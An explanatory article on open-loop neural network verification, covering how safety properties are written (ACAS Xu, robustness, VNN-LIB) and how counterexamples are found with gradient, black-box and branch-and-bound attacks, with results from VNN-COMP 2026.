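# Open-loop neural network verification: stating the problem, finding counterexamples and proving there are none

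## What open-loop verification asks and what its answers mean

Open-loop neural network verification uses mathematical proof to determine what a trained neural network can output. The user specifies a bounded region of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. A program called the verifier then tries to prove that no input in the region produces a forbidden output. It returns a proof, an input from the region that produces a forbidden output, or no decision.

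We need proofs about neural networks because of how people build them. A network is a function with many adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them until the outputs fit a finite set of examples. Nobody specifies what the function should do on other inputs. It mostly does something sensible there, but a very small change to an input can turn a right answer into a wrong one. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, where such errors matter. Each network reads five numbers about the aircraft and a nearby intruder and selects one of five advisories. Among other things, they proved that the advisory is always "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away. This proof covers infinitely many inputs, including those that no test flight or simulation ever produced.

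The term "open-loop" comes from control engineering. A controller works in a loop in which it acts on a system, the system's state changes, and the controller reads the new state before acting again. Open-loop verification analyzes the network alone, as a function from inputs to outputs. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes this as certifying the network in isolation. Closed-loop verification analyzes how the network and the system it controls behave together over time, for instance whether a car under a network's control keeps a safe distance. This is harder because the network's outputs influence its own next inputs, as Everett (2021) explains in *Neural Network Verification in Control*. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) point out in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that an open-loop proof alone does not show that the controlled system is safe, because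 it ignores the physical dynamics. An image classifier that answers once and controls nothing is not part of a loop, so only open-loop verification applies to it.

### The network as a function

A feedforward network computes its output layer by layer, with no memory of earlier inputs. Each layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers h, by a matrix of weights W and adds a list of constants b. This step, Wh + b, is an affine map. The layer then passes each number in the result through a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function. One such number, together with its activation, is a neuron, and the value z that enters the activation function is the neuron's pre-activation. The last layer often has no activation and outputs Wh + b.

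Affine maps alone would be easy to verify, since any stack of them collapses into a single affine map. The activation functions make the problem hard. The most common one in this field is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A ReLU neuron is active when its pre-activation is positive, and it outputs that value unchanged. When the pre-activation is negative, the neuron is inactive and outputs 0. At exactly zero, the two cases agree. Both cases are linear, so if we know which neurons are active, we can replace the whole network with one affine map. But n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive states, and Katz and colleagues showed that deciding even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete.

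With two neurons there are only four combinations, few enough to work through by hand. Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere between −1 and 1:

z1 = x1 + x2

z2 = x1 − x2

y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2)

If both neurons are active, y = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1. This is at least 0 because it is the sum of z1 and z2, which are both at least 0, and at most 2 because x1 cannot exceed 1. If only the first neuron is active, y = x1 + x2, which is at least 0 because the neuron is active and at most 2 because neither input exceeds 1. If only the second neuron is active, y = x1 − x2, which by symmetry also lies between 0 and 2. If neither is active, y is 0.

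| First neuron | Second neuron | y equals | Range of y | Where y is largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | 2·x1 | 0 to 2 | the whole edge x1 = 1 |
| active | inactive | x1 + x2 | 0 to 2 | the corner (1, 1) |
| inactive | active | x1 − x2 | 0 to 2 | the corner (1, −1) |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 | everywhere in this case |

The network's exact output range is [0, 2], because no output falls outside this interval and every value in it occurs when x2 is 0 and x1 is half that value. Drawing up such a table is usually impossible for a network of realistic size, and most verification methods are ways to avoid it.

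### The property and its three verdicts

Let f be the network, X the input region and U the unsafe set, meaning the outputs that must never occur. The region and the unsafe set together make up a property, and the property holds if

for every x in X, f(x) is not in U.

In *Out of the Shadows*, Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025) require that the set of all outputs the network gives on X have no point in common with U. In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Arnon and colleagues (2019) instead describe the permitted outputs and require f(x) to be one of them for every x in X. The two conditions are equivalent when U contains exactly the outputs that are not permitted.

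The negation of the statement is more useful than it looks:

there is an x in X for which f(x) is in U.

Such an x is a counterexample. A claim about infinitely many inputs fails exactly when at least one counterexample exists, so a verifier can treat the whole task as a search that ends with either a counterexample or a proof that there is none. The field's standard file format also frames verification as a search. According to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), a solver given a query in this format returns either an input that satisfies all of the query's conditions or a statement that no such input exists.

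Two properties of the small network will serve as test cases throughout. Both have the full square of inputs as their region.

- With the unsafe set y ≥ 1.5, the property is violated. The input (1, 0) gives z1 = 1 and z2 = 1, so y = 2.
- With the unsafe set y ≥ 2.5, the property holds, because no output exceeds 2.

A verifier can return "holds", "violated" or, if the run ends without a decision, "unknown". Competition results use other words for these verdicts. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the annual contest in which verifiers run on a shared set of problems. In the contest, a specification file describes the counterexample, so "unsat", short for unsatisfiable, means that no counterexample exists and the property holds. "Sat" means that the tool has found a counterexample and the property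 is violated, not that the network satisfies the requirement.

### What tests can prove, and what approximations can prove

Running a network on many random inputs can miss rare violations. For the unsafe set y ≥ 1.5, the violating inputs fill about 14 percent of the square, so a handful of random draws will probably hit one. Raising the threshold to y ≥ 1.999996 shrinks the violating region to about a millionth of the square, and a million random tests then have more than a one-in-three chance of all passing. If they do all pass, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about three inputs in a million violate the property. This bound does not show where those inputs lie, and it assumes that inputs in use are drawn at random from the same distribution as the tests, which an attacker has no reason to ensure.

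With more inputs, a fixed number of tests quickly becomes sparser. A million tests on an even grid allow a thousand values per input for two inputs, about sixteen for five, as in the collision-avoidance networks, and two for twenty. Image networks in the 2026 competition have thousands of inputs.

Even a cleverer search cannot prove that there are no counterexamples by failing to find one. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 networks to give a wrong answer at certain chosen points while resisting, as far as possible, the attacks researchers usually use to look for counterexamples. This produced 206 counterexamples that such attacks miss. SobolBox, an entry in the 2026 competition, nevertheless answers "holds" on the basis of a search. It samples the region, runs an optimiser from the most promising points, and gives that answer if the range of outputs it has found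 excludes a violation. Its developer calls these answers high-confidence but unsound. On 21 problems about image-generating networks, Ladner and colleagues record two penalties against SobolBox. Their tables do not separate penalties for wrong answers from penalties for missing counterexamples, but the counts are consistent with SobolBox having overlooked two violations, since the two leading tools found twelve counterexamples in that set and SobolBox found ten.

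To prove that a property holds, a method has to account for all inputs in X at once. Most methods do this by computing an enclosure, an outer approximation that contains every output the network can give on X and possibly other points. If the enclosure has no point in common with U, neither do the real outputs, and the property holds. The proof is valid even if the enclosure is crude, as long as it leaves out no possible output.

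An overlap between the enclosure and the unsafe set does not prove that the property is violated. Since z1 and z2 each lie between −2 and 2, each ReLU outputs at most 2, so y lies between 0 and 4. This bound is true but loose, because z1 and z2 add up to 2·x1 and can never both be 2. The enclosure [0, 4] overlaps both the unsafe set y ≥ 1.5 and the unsafe set y ≥ 2.5, although the property is violated in the first case and holds in the second, so the overlap alone can't distinguish the two cases. A point such as y = 3 is only a spurious counterexample, meaning that it violates the property in the approximation but no input to the actual network produces it. Liu and colleagues warn that a solver that reports "violated" because of such an overlap can be wrong. The correct answer is "unknown", or "don't know", as *FAME* (2026) words it.

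The one exception is when the enclosure lies entirely inside U, which makes every input in the region a counterexample. This has little practical use, because a single run of the network would also have shown the violation. In every other case, "violated" needs an actual input and its actual output. When tools in the competition disagree, the one that answers "violated" must produce a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it themselves.

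### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it answers "holds" only when the property does hold. It is complete if, given enough time, it decides every property that it accepts. Neither guarantee is much use alone, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "holds" is complete. The interval arithmetic that gave [0, 4] is sound but incomplete, because it cannot settle y ≥ 2.5. Working through all combinations of active and inactive neurons is both sound and complete, but the time it takes grows exponentially in the worst case, so in practice a complete verifier still returns "unknown" when it runs out of time.

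Papers define soundness and completeness differently. Liu and colleagues count a false "violated" as a failure of completeness. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) counts it as a failure of soundness, because it requires a sound verifier to produce only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples. A tool that reports spurious counterexamples may therefore count as sound in one paper and unsound in another. Both definitions count a false "holds", the more dangerous mistake, as a failure of soundness.

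The competition awards ten points for a correct answer and none for "unknown", and deducts 150 for a wrong one, which gives some idea of how its organisers weigh the errors. That weighting seems about right for safety work, where people keep working on an undecided property but deploy the network after a false proof.

### The order of work

Verification starts with writing the property, which means choosing X and U to express what the network's users care about. The next step is usually an attack, a search for a counterexample that uses the network's slopes to move towards the unsafe set. The attack comes early because it takes little compute and no further steps are needed if it succeeds. If it fails, the verifier computes an enclosure of the outputs and compares it with U. If the two overlap, the verifier splits the problem, by cutting the input region into pieces or by treating a neuron's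 active and inactive cases separately, and computes an enclosure for each part. These enclosures are usually tighter because the parts are smaller. The order can vary. Koller and colleagues compute the enclosure first and attack only where it overlaps the unsafe set, repeating both steps after every split.

SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry in the 2026 competition, gives a rough idea of how many problems the early steps can settle. It tries an attack, then computes bounds, and never splits. In the main track it settled 1,551 of 3,373 problems, 1,007 of them by finding a counterexample. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, which also splits and has other refinements, settled 3,164.

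The last step is to check the verdict. Running the network once on the reported input is enough to check a "violated" verdict, except in borderline cases where rounding decides the outcome. A "holds" verdict comes with no such input, so trust in it depends on whether the verifier's mathematics and code are correct and whether the network it analysed computes the same numbers as the network in use.

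## Writing the property: choosing the input region and the unsafe set

A verifier can check only a property stated in numbers. The requirement that a collision-avoidance system "never ignore an intruder straight ahead" does not specify how near the intruder is, how fast the two aircraft fly, or which outputs count as ignoring it. Whoever writes the property has to choose these numbers, and no verifier can check whether they were chosen well.

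### The ACAS Xu networks and their properties

Katz and colleagues studied prototype neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system. Its developers first stored the system's advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. To replace the table, they trained neural networks that take up less than 3 megabytes.

The system has seven inputs. The developers fixed two of them, the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds), and trained one network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers and reads the other five inputs:

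| Input | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance to the intruder | feet |
| θ | direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading | radians |
| ψ | heading of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading | radians |
| v_own | the aircraft's own speed | feet per second |
| v_int | the intruder's speed | feet per second |

The outputs are five scores, one for each advisory: "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Most classifiers pick the highest, so it is easy to reverse an inequality by mistake.

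Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks, and the field still uses them as a standard test. Property 3 deals with an intruder that is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. Its input region is

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800

−0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06

ψ ≥ 3.10

v_own ≥ 980

v_int ≥ 960

and "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score anywhere in it. The region has to be bounded, so the missing upper limits come from the range of each input. Angles stop at π, and speeds never exceed 1,200 feet per second in any of the ten properties that limit them from above. At ψ = π the intruder flies exactly the opposite way, and 3.10 is within about 2.4 degrees of that. But angles wrap around, so an intruder with ψ = −3.12 is also flying almost straight at the aircraft, and the region leaves it out.

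Katz and colleagues proved property 3 on all 42 networks they checked. They left out the three networks used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and at least 60 seconds remain before loss of vertical separation, presumably because "clear of conflict" can be a reasonable answer with that much time left. According to Ladner and colleagues, the annual competition checks the property on all 45 networks, so a violation on one of the extra three is not necessarily a fault.

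Property 2 shows how an expert's expectation can be wrong. It requires that "clear of conflict" never has the highest (worst) score when the intruder is far away and much slower. Katz and colleagues found counterexamples on 35 of 36 networks, but the behaviour was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is distant. A counterexample to property 8 exposed a real disagreement with the lookup table, and the plan was to retrain the network. Both properties were violated, and deciding whether the fault lay in the property or the network required knowledge of the system.

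All ten properties concern single advisories. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) deals with what happens when the advisories steer a simulated aircraft.

### Turning the unsafe set into one number

Let y1 be the score for "clear of conflict" and y2 to y5 the other four. Property 3 is violated if y1 ≤ y2, y1 ≤ y3, y1 ≤ y4 and y1 ≤ y5 all hold at some input in the region. Each inequality describes a half-space, meaning all the points on one side of a flat boundary, and the unsafe set is the intersection of the four. The differences y1 − yj are linear margins. All four inequalities hold exactly when the largest margin is at most zero, so the property holds if

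max(y1 − y2, y1 − y3, y1 − y4, y1 − y5) > 0 for every x in X.

*SpecRepair* (2021) gives the same condition as y1 > min(y2, …, y5).

Property 10 is the other way round. For a distant intruder, "clear of conflict" must have the lowest score, so a single lower score is enough for a violation. The unsafe set is now a union of half-spaces, and if we count ties as violations, the property holds if

min(y2 − y1, y3 − y1, y4 − y1, y5 − y1) > 0 for every x in X.

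The minimum is easier to verify, because we can prove each of the four margins positive separately. This doesn't work for the maximum. "Clear of conflict" might lose to strong left at one input and to strong right at another, so perhaps no single margin is positive everywhere. One remedy is to build the maximum into the network using the identity max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b).

In either case the verifier must determine whether one number, the combined margin, can reach zero or less within the region. In the small network from the previous section, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), the unsafe set y ≥ 2.5 gives the margin 2.5 − y. Its minimum over the region is 0.5, so the property holds. If the unsafe set is y ≥ 1.5 instead, the minimum is −0.5 and the property fails.

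### Robustness, output ranges and monotonicity

Local robustness is the most common property for classifiers. Take an input x0, such as a photograph, whose correct class is c. The network is robust at x0 with radius ε if

‖x − x0‖∞ ≤ ε implies f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every other class j.

The ℓ∞ norm ‖x − x0‖∞ is the largest change in any single input, so the region ‖x − x0‖∞ ≤ ε is a box with sides of length 2ε. Katz and colleagues tested five points on one ACAS Xu network. At one point, they found a violation for ε = 0.05 and proved there was none for ε = 0.025, so the largest safe ε lies in between. At another, the proof took 6 seconds for ε = 0.01 and about four hours for ε = 0.1.

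A single radius makes sense only if the inputs share a scale. A change of 0.1 is trivial for a distance in feet but amounts to nearly six degrees for an angle in radians. Local robustness is also the wrong requirement near a correct decision boundary, where the answer should change. When *DeepSafe* (2017) reported violations on one of the ACAS Xu networks, experts on the system dismissed them as small-range or border cases.

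An if-then property gives an output range for a range of inputs:

l ≤ x ≤ u implies a ≤ f(x) ≤ b.

If a property requires f(x) to stay between a and b, its margin is the smaller of f(x) − a and b − f(x). Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, contributed such properties to the competition. They apply to networks that estimate the remaining useful life of a component from sensor readings, and they require the estimate to fall within an expected range when the readings are within given ranges.

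Monotonicity requires that the output never falls when an input rises:

x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′).

Here x ≤ x′ can apply to every input or only to selected ones, with the others held equal. For example, a network that estimates how many rows a database query will return should be monotone. The small network is monotone in x1 because raising x1 never lowers the output of either ReLU. It is not monotone in x2 because, when x1 is 0, y equals |x2|, which falls from 1 to 0 as x2 rises from −1 to 0.

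No unsafe set for a single output can express monotonicity, because it compares two runs of the network. The usual solution is to place two copies side by side and treat the pair (x, x′) as one input. Global robustness needs the same construction. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, define it for an output f_k and a whole input domain Ω as

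‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε implies |f_k(x) − f_k(x′)| ≤ δ, for all x and x′ in Ω.

The small network satisfies this with δ = 2ε. Global robustness is much harder to prove than local robustness because the second copy doubles the number of ReLU neurons and the region is no longer a small box around one point. Katz and colleagues proved it only for small networks.

### Adding layers to express richer properties

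Many verifiers accept only a box of inputs and linear conditions on the outputs. Adding layers to the network can often make other properties fit this form.

Layers added to the end of a network can compute the quantity that the property restricts. One set of competition problems concerns networks that predict how to run a power grid. The predictions should satisfy physical constraints that involve sines, cosines and squares, which the older specification format could not express. The proposers therefore added layers that compute how much each prediction violates the constraints, and the unsafe set consists of violations above a threshold.

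A skip connection, which carries the inputs unchanged to the output, helps when the permitted outputs depend on the input. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, approximated a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by a different linear formula in each small cell of the aircraft's states. They then had to prove that the network stays close to the formula:

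Ax + b + L ≤ f(x) ≤ Ax + b + U.

These limits depend on x, so f(x) has no fixed unsafe set. A skip connection lets the network output both x and f(x), and one more linear layer can then compute f(x) − Ax − b, which must lie between the constants L and U. The property can now be expressed, but it may still be hard to verify. The two tools tested failed on around 80 percent of the cells, either running out of time or stopping with an error.

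Adding layers in front of a network changes what the input region represents. The taxiing controller reads a camera image of 8 by 16 pixels, and most of the images in a box in pixel space would be noise. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues therefore used an image generator from earlier work, a network trained to produce the camera's view from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The generator and controller together form one network with four inputs, so a box of inputs now describes a set of plausible images. Another competition benchmark puts a generator that shears handwritten digits in front of a digit classifier. In both cases, the proof covers only images the generator can produce. For example, if the taxiing generator never learned to produce a wet runway, the proof does not apply to one.

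### VNN-LIB, the common file format

Each competition problem consists of a network file in ONNX, a widely used format for trained networks, and a property file in VNN-LIB. A VNN-LIB 1.0 file lists assertions about the network's inputs, named X_0, X_1 and so on, and its outputs, named Y_0, Y_1 and so on. Roy and colleagues point out that version 1.0 had no formal grammar, so developers wrote tools that accepted incompatible variants. They add that it could describe only one network with a single input array and a single output array, and that users could not specify whether a tool should reason about real numbers or about the rounded numbers that computers use.

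Matthew Daggitt, one of the developers, announced version 2.0 on the field's mailing list, *vnn-list*, on 14 December 2025. The new version has a formal grammar, and each file declares its networks and the shapes and number types of their inputs and outputs. A file can declare several networks, constrain values in hidden layers and use nonlinear operations such as multiplying two variables. But the grammar has no sine or cosine, so the power-grid properties still need their extra layers. Roy and colleagues also define exactly which mathematical problem each file represents.

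After a line with the version number, the specification for the small network and the unsafe set y ≥ 1.5 looks like this:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (>= Y[0] 1.5))
```

Indices start at zero, so X[0] is x1. The assertions describe a counterexample, so the last line contains the unsafe set, not the requirement. The correct answer is "sat", and replacing 1.5 with 2.5 changes it to "unsat". A user who chooses the type "real" allows the tool to ignore rounding and accepts that the result may be wrong for the network as it actually runs. With "float32", the question is about 32-bit floating-point numbers instead.

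To check that y never falls as x1 rises, we declare the network twice:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A real [2])
  (declare-output B real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input C real [2])
  (declare-output D real [1]))

(assert (<= A[0] C[0]))
(assert (== A[1] C[1]))
(assert (> B[0] D[0]))
```

The bounds on A and C are the same as before. The "equal-to" line marks both declarations as referring to the same file, so the tool can reuse bounds from one copy for the other. In version 1.0, users had to merge the copies into a new network, so they verified a different file from the one they deployed.

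In the 2026 competition, every benchmark in the main track had a version 2.0 specification. Tools could read most of these specifications and used version 1.0 for the rest.

### Regions that miss the inputs that matter

People who write properties are tempted to shrink the input region until the proof succeeds. The MetaRoom benchmark, which concerns robots that recognise indoor objects, covers camera movements on the order of 10 micrometres and rotations of about 0.00025 degrees, but no robot holds its camera that still. The region also contains many images that no camera movement would produce, because it is a box defined by the lowest and highest value of each pixel during the movement, and each pixel can vary independently within the box.

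Ordinary robustness boxes for images have the same two weaknesses. A radius of 1/255, which the competition uses for some photographs, allows each colour value to change by one step on the usual 0 to 255 scale. A shadow or a slight turn of the camera can change many pixels by far more, so the proof doesn't cover those images, even though it covers countless patterns of faint noise.

It is harder still to say what a box contains when the input is text. The safeNLP benchmark has 1,080 problems about two small text classifiers, one of which should recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) describe the underlying method, which starts from a sentence such as "Are you a robot?" and generates variants with changed characters, changed words or entirely new phrasing. A separate model, Sentence-BERT, converts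 each variant into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent the sentence's meaning. The input region is the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains the embeddings of all the variants. The property requires the classifier, which has 128 hidden ReLU neurons, to assign the intended class to every point in the box.

A "holds" verdict therefore covers any sentence whose embedding falls inside the box, including sentences nobody has tried. It does not show that the classifier recognises every way of asking the question, because another phrasing may fall outside the box. Casadio and colleagues also point out that usually only a tiny fraction of the points in such a region correspond to real sentences, a mismatch between the geometry and the language that they call the embedding gap.

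The box can also contain sentences that belong to the other class. For example, the language model Vicuna rephrased a message from someone who likes chatting to humans and asks whether the chatbot is one as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If the embedding of this new sentence lies in the box, proving that the classifier assigns the intended class to the whole box also proves that it misclassifies the sentence.

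A smaller region is less likely to include such sentences, but the proof then covers fewer unseen sentences. Casadio and colleagues found this trade-off when they used boxes of a fixed radius around single sentences. Boxes fitted to the variants were easier to verify and more likely to contain new sentences with the same meaning, partly because of their size and partly because of their shape. I would trust a safeNLP-style proof more if it came with counts of the unseen rephrasings and the wrong-class sentences inside the verified boxes, both of which their method provides.

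### Units and normalisation

A region can be sensible on paper and still reach the verifier with the wrong numbers. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, give an example in which a network keeps a car on a road 6 metres wide in a crosswind. The network reads the current and previous sensor measurements of the car's position, p and q, in metres from the centre of the road. Their safety proof for the car needs the following property, where 3.25 is half the width of the road plus the largest sensor error:

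|p| ≤ 3.25 and |q| ≤ 3.25 implies |f + 2p − q| < 1.25.

But the network, like most, takes normalised inputs rather than positions in metres. A preprocessing step maps positions from −4 to 4 metres onto the range from 0 to 1 with the formula u = (p + 4)/8, so the correct bounds for the network's first input are 0.09375 ≤ u ≤ 0.90625. The second input has the same bounds.

Suppose someone converts the bounds by hand and then runs a script that normalises them again. The new bounds are about 0.512 and 0.613, which correspond to positions between 0.09 and 0.91 metres on one side of the centre. The verifier then checks only an eighth of the intended range for each measurement, or a sixty-fourth of the region, and may well return "holds" with no sign of the mistake. The output condition needs converting too. With v as the normalised form of q, 2p − q becomes 16u − 8v − 4, so a proof about 2u −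 v would not apply to the car.

The risk grows when a team writes the same property several times, for training, for the verifier and for a proof about the rest of the system, and relies on informal judgement that the versions agree. Daggitt and colleagues built a language called Vehicle to let users write the property once, in metres, along with the normalisation formula. The software translates it for each tool, and an engineer who knows cars but not machine learning can check the original.

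## Searching for a counterexample before attempting a proof

Strong verifiers search for a counterexample early, because one violating input disproves the property and usually takes far less time to find than a proof. The run times that Ladner and colleagues list for the 2026 competition show the difference. On the ACAS Xu networks, Bright, a verifier from the University of Kent, usually found a counterexample in less than half a second but often took more than ten seconds to prove that a property holds. α,β-CROWN, the winner, took about 0.3 seconds for most violations and typically 1.4 to 2.5 seconds for a proof. If the property does hold, the search finds nothing but adds little to the total time.

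### Projected gradient descent

The usual method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls arguably the most widely used and powerful attack of those that follow a network's slopes. *Torchattacks* (2020), which describes a software library of attacks, credits it to Madry and colleagues. For verification, PGD tries to lower the margin m(x), the number that is zero or less exactly when x violates the property. It works as follows:

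1. Pick a random starting point x in the region X.
2. Run the network and compute m(x). If the margin is zero or less, stop and report x.
3. Compute the gradient ∇m(x), which lists the slope of the margin with respect to each input.
4. Move every input by a fixed step α in the direction that lowers the margin.
5. Project the result back onto X. If X is a box, this means resetting any value that has passed a limit to that limit.
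6. Repeat from step 2. After a set number of steps without success, start again from a new random point.

Steps 3 to 5 amount to one formula, in which Π_X is the projection:

x ← Π_X(x − α · sign(∇m(x)))

The formula uses only the sign of each slope because the inputs in a box can move independently. If the margin were linear, its lowest value would be at a corner of the box, and the signs would determine which one. But a single step size does not suit inputs in different units. In property 3 of the ACAS Xu networks, the distance varies by 300 feet and the direction by 0.12 radians, so α should be a fraction of each input's range.

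Many properties have several margins. For a classifier, an input assigned to any wrong class is a counterexample, so *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) attacks each wrong class separately. Property 3 is harder to attack because "clear of conflict" has to beat all four other advisories at the same input. The margin is the largest of four differences, and each step follows the slope of only one of them.

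For the small network y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) with the unsafe set y ≥ 1.5, the margin is 1.5 − y. Suppose the search starts at (0.2, 0.1) with α = 0.5. Both neurons are active there, so y = 2·x1 and the margin changes only with x1.

| | x1 | x2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| After one step | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| After two steps | 1.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 |

The second step would have taken x1 to 1.2, and the projection moved it back to 1. The search stops there, since y is above 1.5.

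A search that starts at (−0.5, 0) never moves, because both neurons are inactive and y is 0 at every nearby point, so the gradient is zero. The same happens wherever x1 is less than −|x2|, a triangle that covers a quarter of the square. From the other three quarters, the search finds a counterexample within three steps. If we draw k starting points uniformly at random, all of them fail with probability 0.25^k, which is about one in a thousand for five starting points and one in a million for ten.

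Five random tests without gradient steps would miss the violation 47 percent of the time. The advantage of gradient search over random testing grows as violations become rarer. With the threshold at 1.999996, even a million random tests can easily miss every violation, but a gradient search succeeds from three quarters of starting points in at most four steps.

On a real network, nobody knows what share of the starting points is useless. Zhang and colleagues point out that gradient searches can also stop at a local minimum, where every small move raises the margin even though it is lower elsewhere. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) notes that restarts help most attacks, especially against networks trained to resist attacks.

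### Searches that do not rely on the gradient

Some networks, such as the traffic-sign classifiers in one set of competition problems, have almost no usable slopes because their activation is the sign function, which is flat everywhere except for a jump at zero. On these problems, α,β-CROWN found 36 violations, while PyRAT, which came third overall, found one.

A black-box search avoids the problem by using only the network's inputs and outputs. SobolBox begins with a Sobol sequence, a set of points that covers the region more evenly than random draws. If none of them is a counterexample, it refines the most promising ones with two optimisers. The first is a particle swarm, which moves many points through the region and pulls them towards the best ones found so far. The second is L-BFGS-B, a standard method for finding a local optimum inside a box. For problems with only binary inputs, SobolBox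 rounds its samples to 0 or 1 and uses an optimiser for discrete choices.

This approach suits networks with few inputs. *BoxRL-NNV* (Das, 2025), which describes an earlier tool by SobolBox's developer, reports finding 15 violations in 50 ACAS Xu problems with just 20 sample points per input and one round of L-BFGS-B. With thousands of inputs, even a million points leave most of the region unexplored.

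Verifiers can also get candidates from their own approximations with little extra computation. Suppose a verifier has computed the bound y ≤ x1 + 2 over the whole square. This bound is loose, but it is highest along the edge x1 = 1, so the verifier can try running the network at a point there, such as (1, 0). The bound gives 3 and the network gives 2, so the point is a real counterexample if the unsafe outputs are y ≥ 1.5. If they are y ≥ 2.5, the counterexample is spurious and the verifier has to continue. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) describes a verifier that tests such points in addition to running PGD. The verifier gets new candidates every time it splits the problem and computes new bounds, so this search is useful throughout a proof attempt.

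### Attacks guided by branch and bound

Zhang and colleagues designed BaB-Attack for cases in which attacks that use little compute fail and verifiers cannot find a proof. It searches over activation patterns, the combinations of active and inactive neurons, rather than over inputs. The network is affine within each pattern, so linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, can find the exact lowest margin there. The difficulty is choosing which of the many patterns to examine.

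BaB-Attack searches from two directions at once. The top-down search fixes the states of a few neurons at a time and uses a verifier to compute a lower bound on the margin for each partial pattern. If the bound is positive, the pattern contains no counterexample and the search drops it. The search then picks a limited number of the remaining patterns at random, favouring those with the lowest bounds, and fixes more neurons in them. Because an attack, unlike a proof, doesn't have to cover every remaining pattern, it can skip most of them and quickly reach patterns with many fixed neurons.

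The bottom-up search starts from near misses, inputs at which a fast attack brought the margin close to zero but not below it. It keeps most of a near miss's activation pattern and frees the neurons whose states differ most among the near misses. An integer-programming solver then looks for the best states for those neurons. In the small network, we can free the first neuron at the point (−0.5, 0), where PGD was stuck, and keep the second inactive. The largest possible y is then 2, at the corner (1, 1), so changing one neuron's state is enough to leave the flat triangle.

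To test BaB-Attack, Zhang and colleagues started with six image classifiers trained to resist attacks and 10,000 test images for each. They ran two gradient attacks with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts each, then a collection of other attacks called AutoAttack, and finally α,β-CROWN. This left 3,200 cases with neither a counterexample nor a proof. BaB-Attack found counterexamples in 88 of them. A general integer-programming solver with the same one-hour limit found them in 56, and the best of six further attacks that search over inputs found them in seven.

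Most of the gain seems to come from the near misses. On a network with 616 undecided cases, the verifier-guided top-down search found six counterexamples on its own and 31 when combined with the bottom-up search. Successful runs took between 36 and 167 seconds on average, depending on the network, whereas gradient attacks often take only a few seconds. BaB-Attack is therefore worth running only after the faster attacks have failed. It is now part of α,β-CROWN, as Zhang noted in the talk *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*.

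### How many violations simple attacks find

The 2026 competition allows a rough comparison of these methods. SuperSimple searches only with PGD, SobolBox uses no gradients from the network, and α,β-CROWN combines attacks with a full verifier. The table gives the number of violations each tool found in the main track and in five of its 24 problem sets.

| Problem set | Number of inputs | α,β-CROWN | SuperSimple | SobolBox |
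|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 30 | 662 | 662 | 203 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 47 | 38 | 42 |
| SAT ReLU | 2 to 100 | 50 | 34 | 49 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 33 | 33 | not entered |
| SoundnessBench | about 12,000 | 45 | 0 | not entered |
| All 24 sets | | 1,182 | 1,007 | 355 |

SuperSimple found 85 percent as many violations as the winner, α,β-CROWN, but its total depends heavily on safeNLP. On the other sets combined, SuperSimple found 345 violations and α,β-CROWN found 520. Weak search explains little of this gap, though. Of the 175 missing violations, 95 are in six sets where SuperSimple settled no problems. One of these is the Collins Aerospace set on component lifetimes, where eight tools found all 17 violations, so SuperSimple probably had trouble running the networks. Another 45 are in SoundnessBench, where Zhou and colleagues planted counterexamples that such attacks would miss. On all the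 remaining sets, including safeNLP, SuperSimple found 1,007 violations and α,β-CROWN found 1,042.
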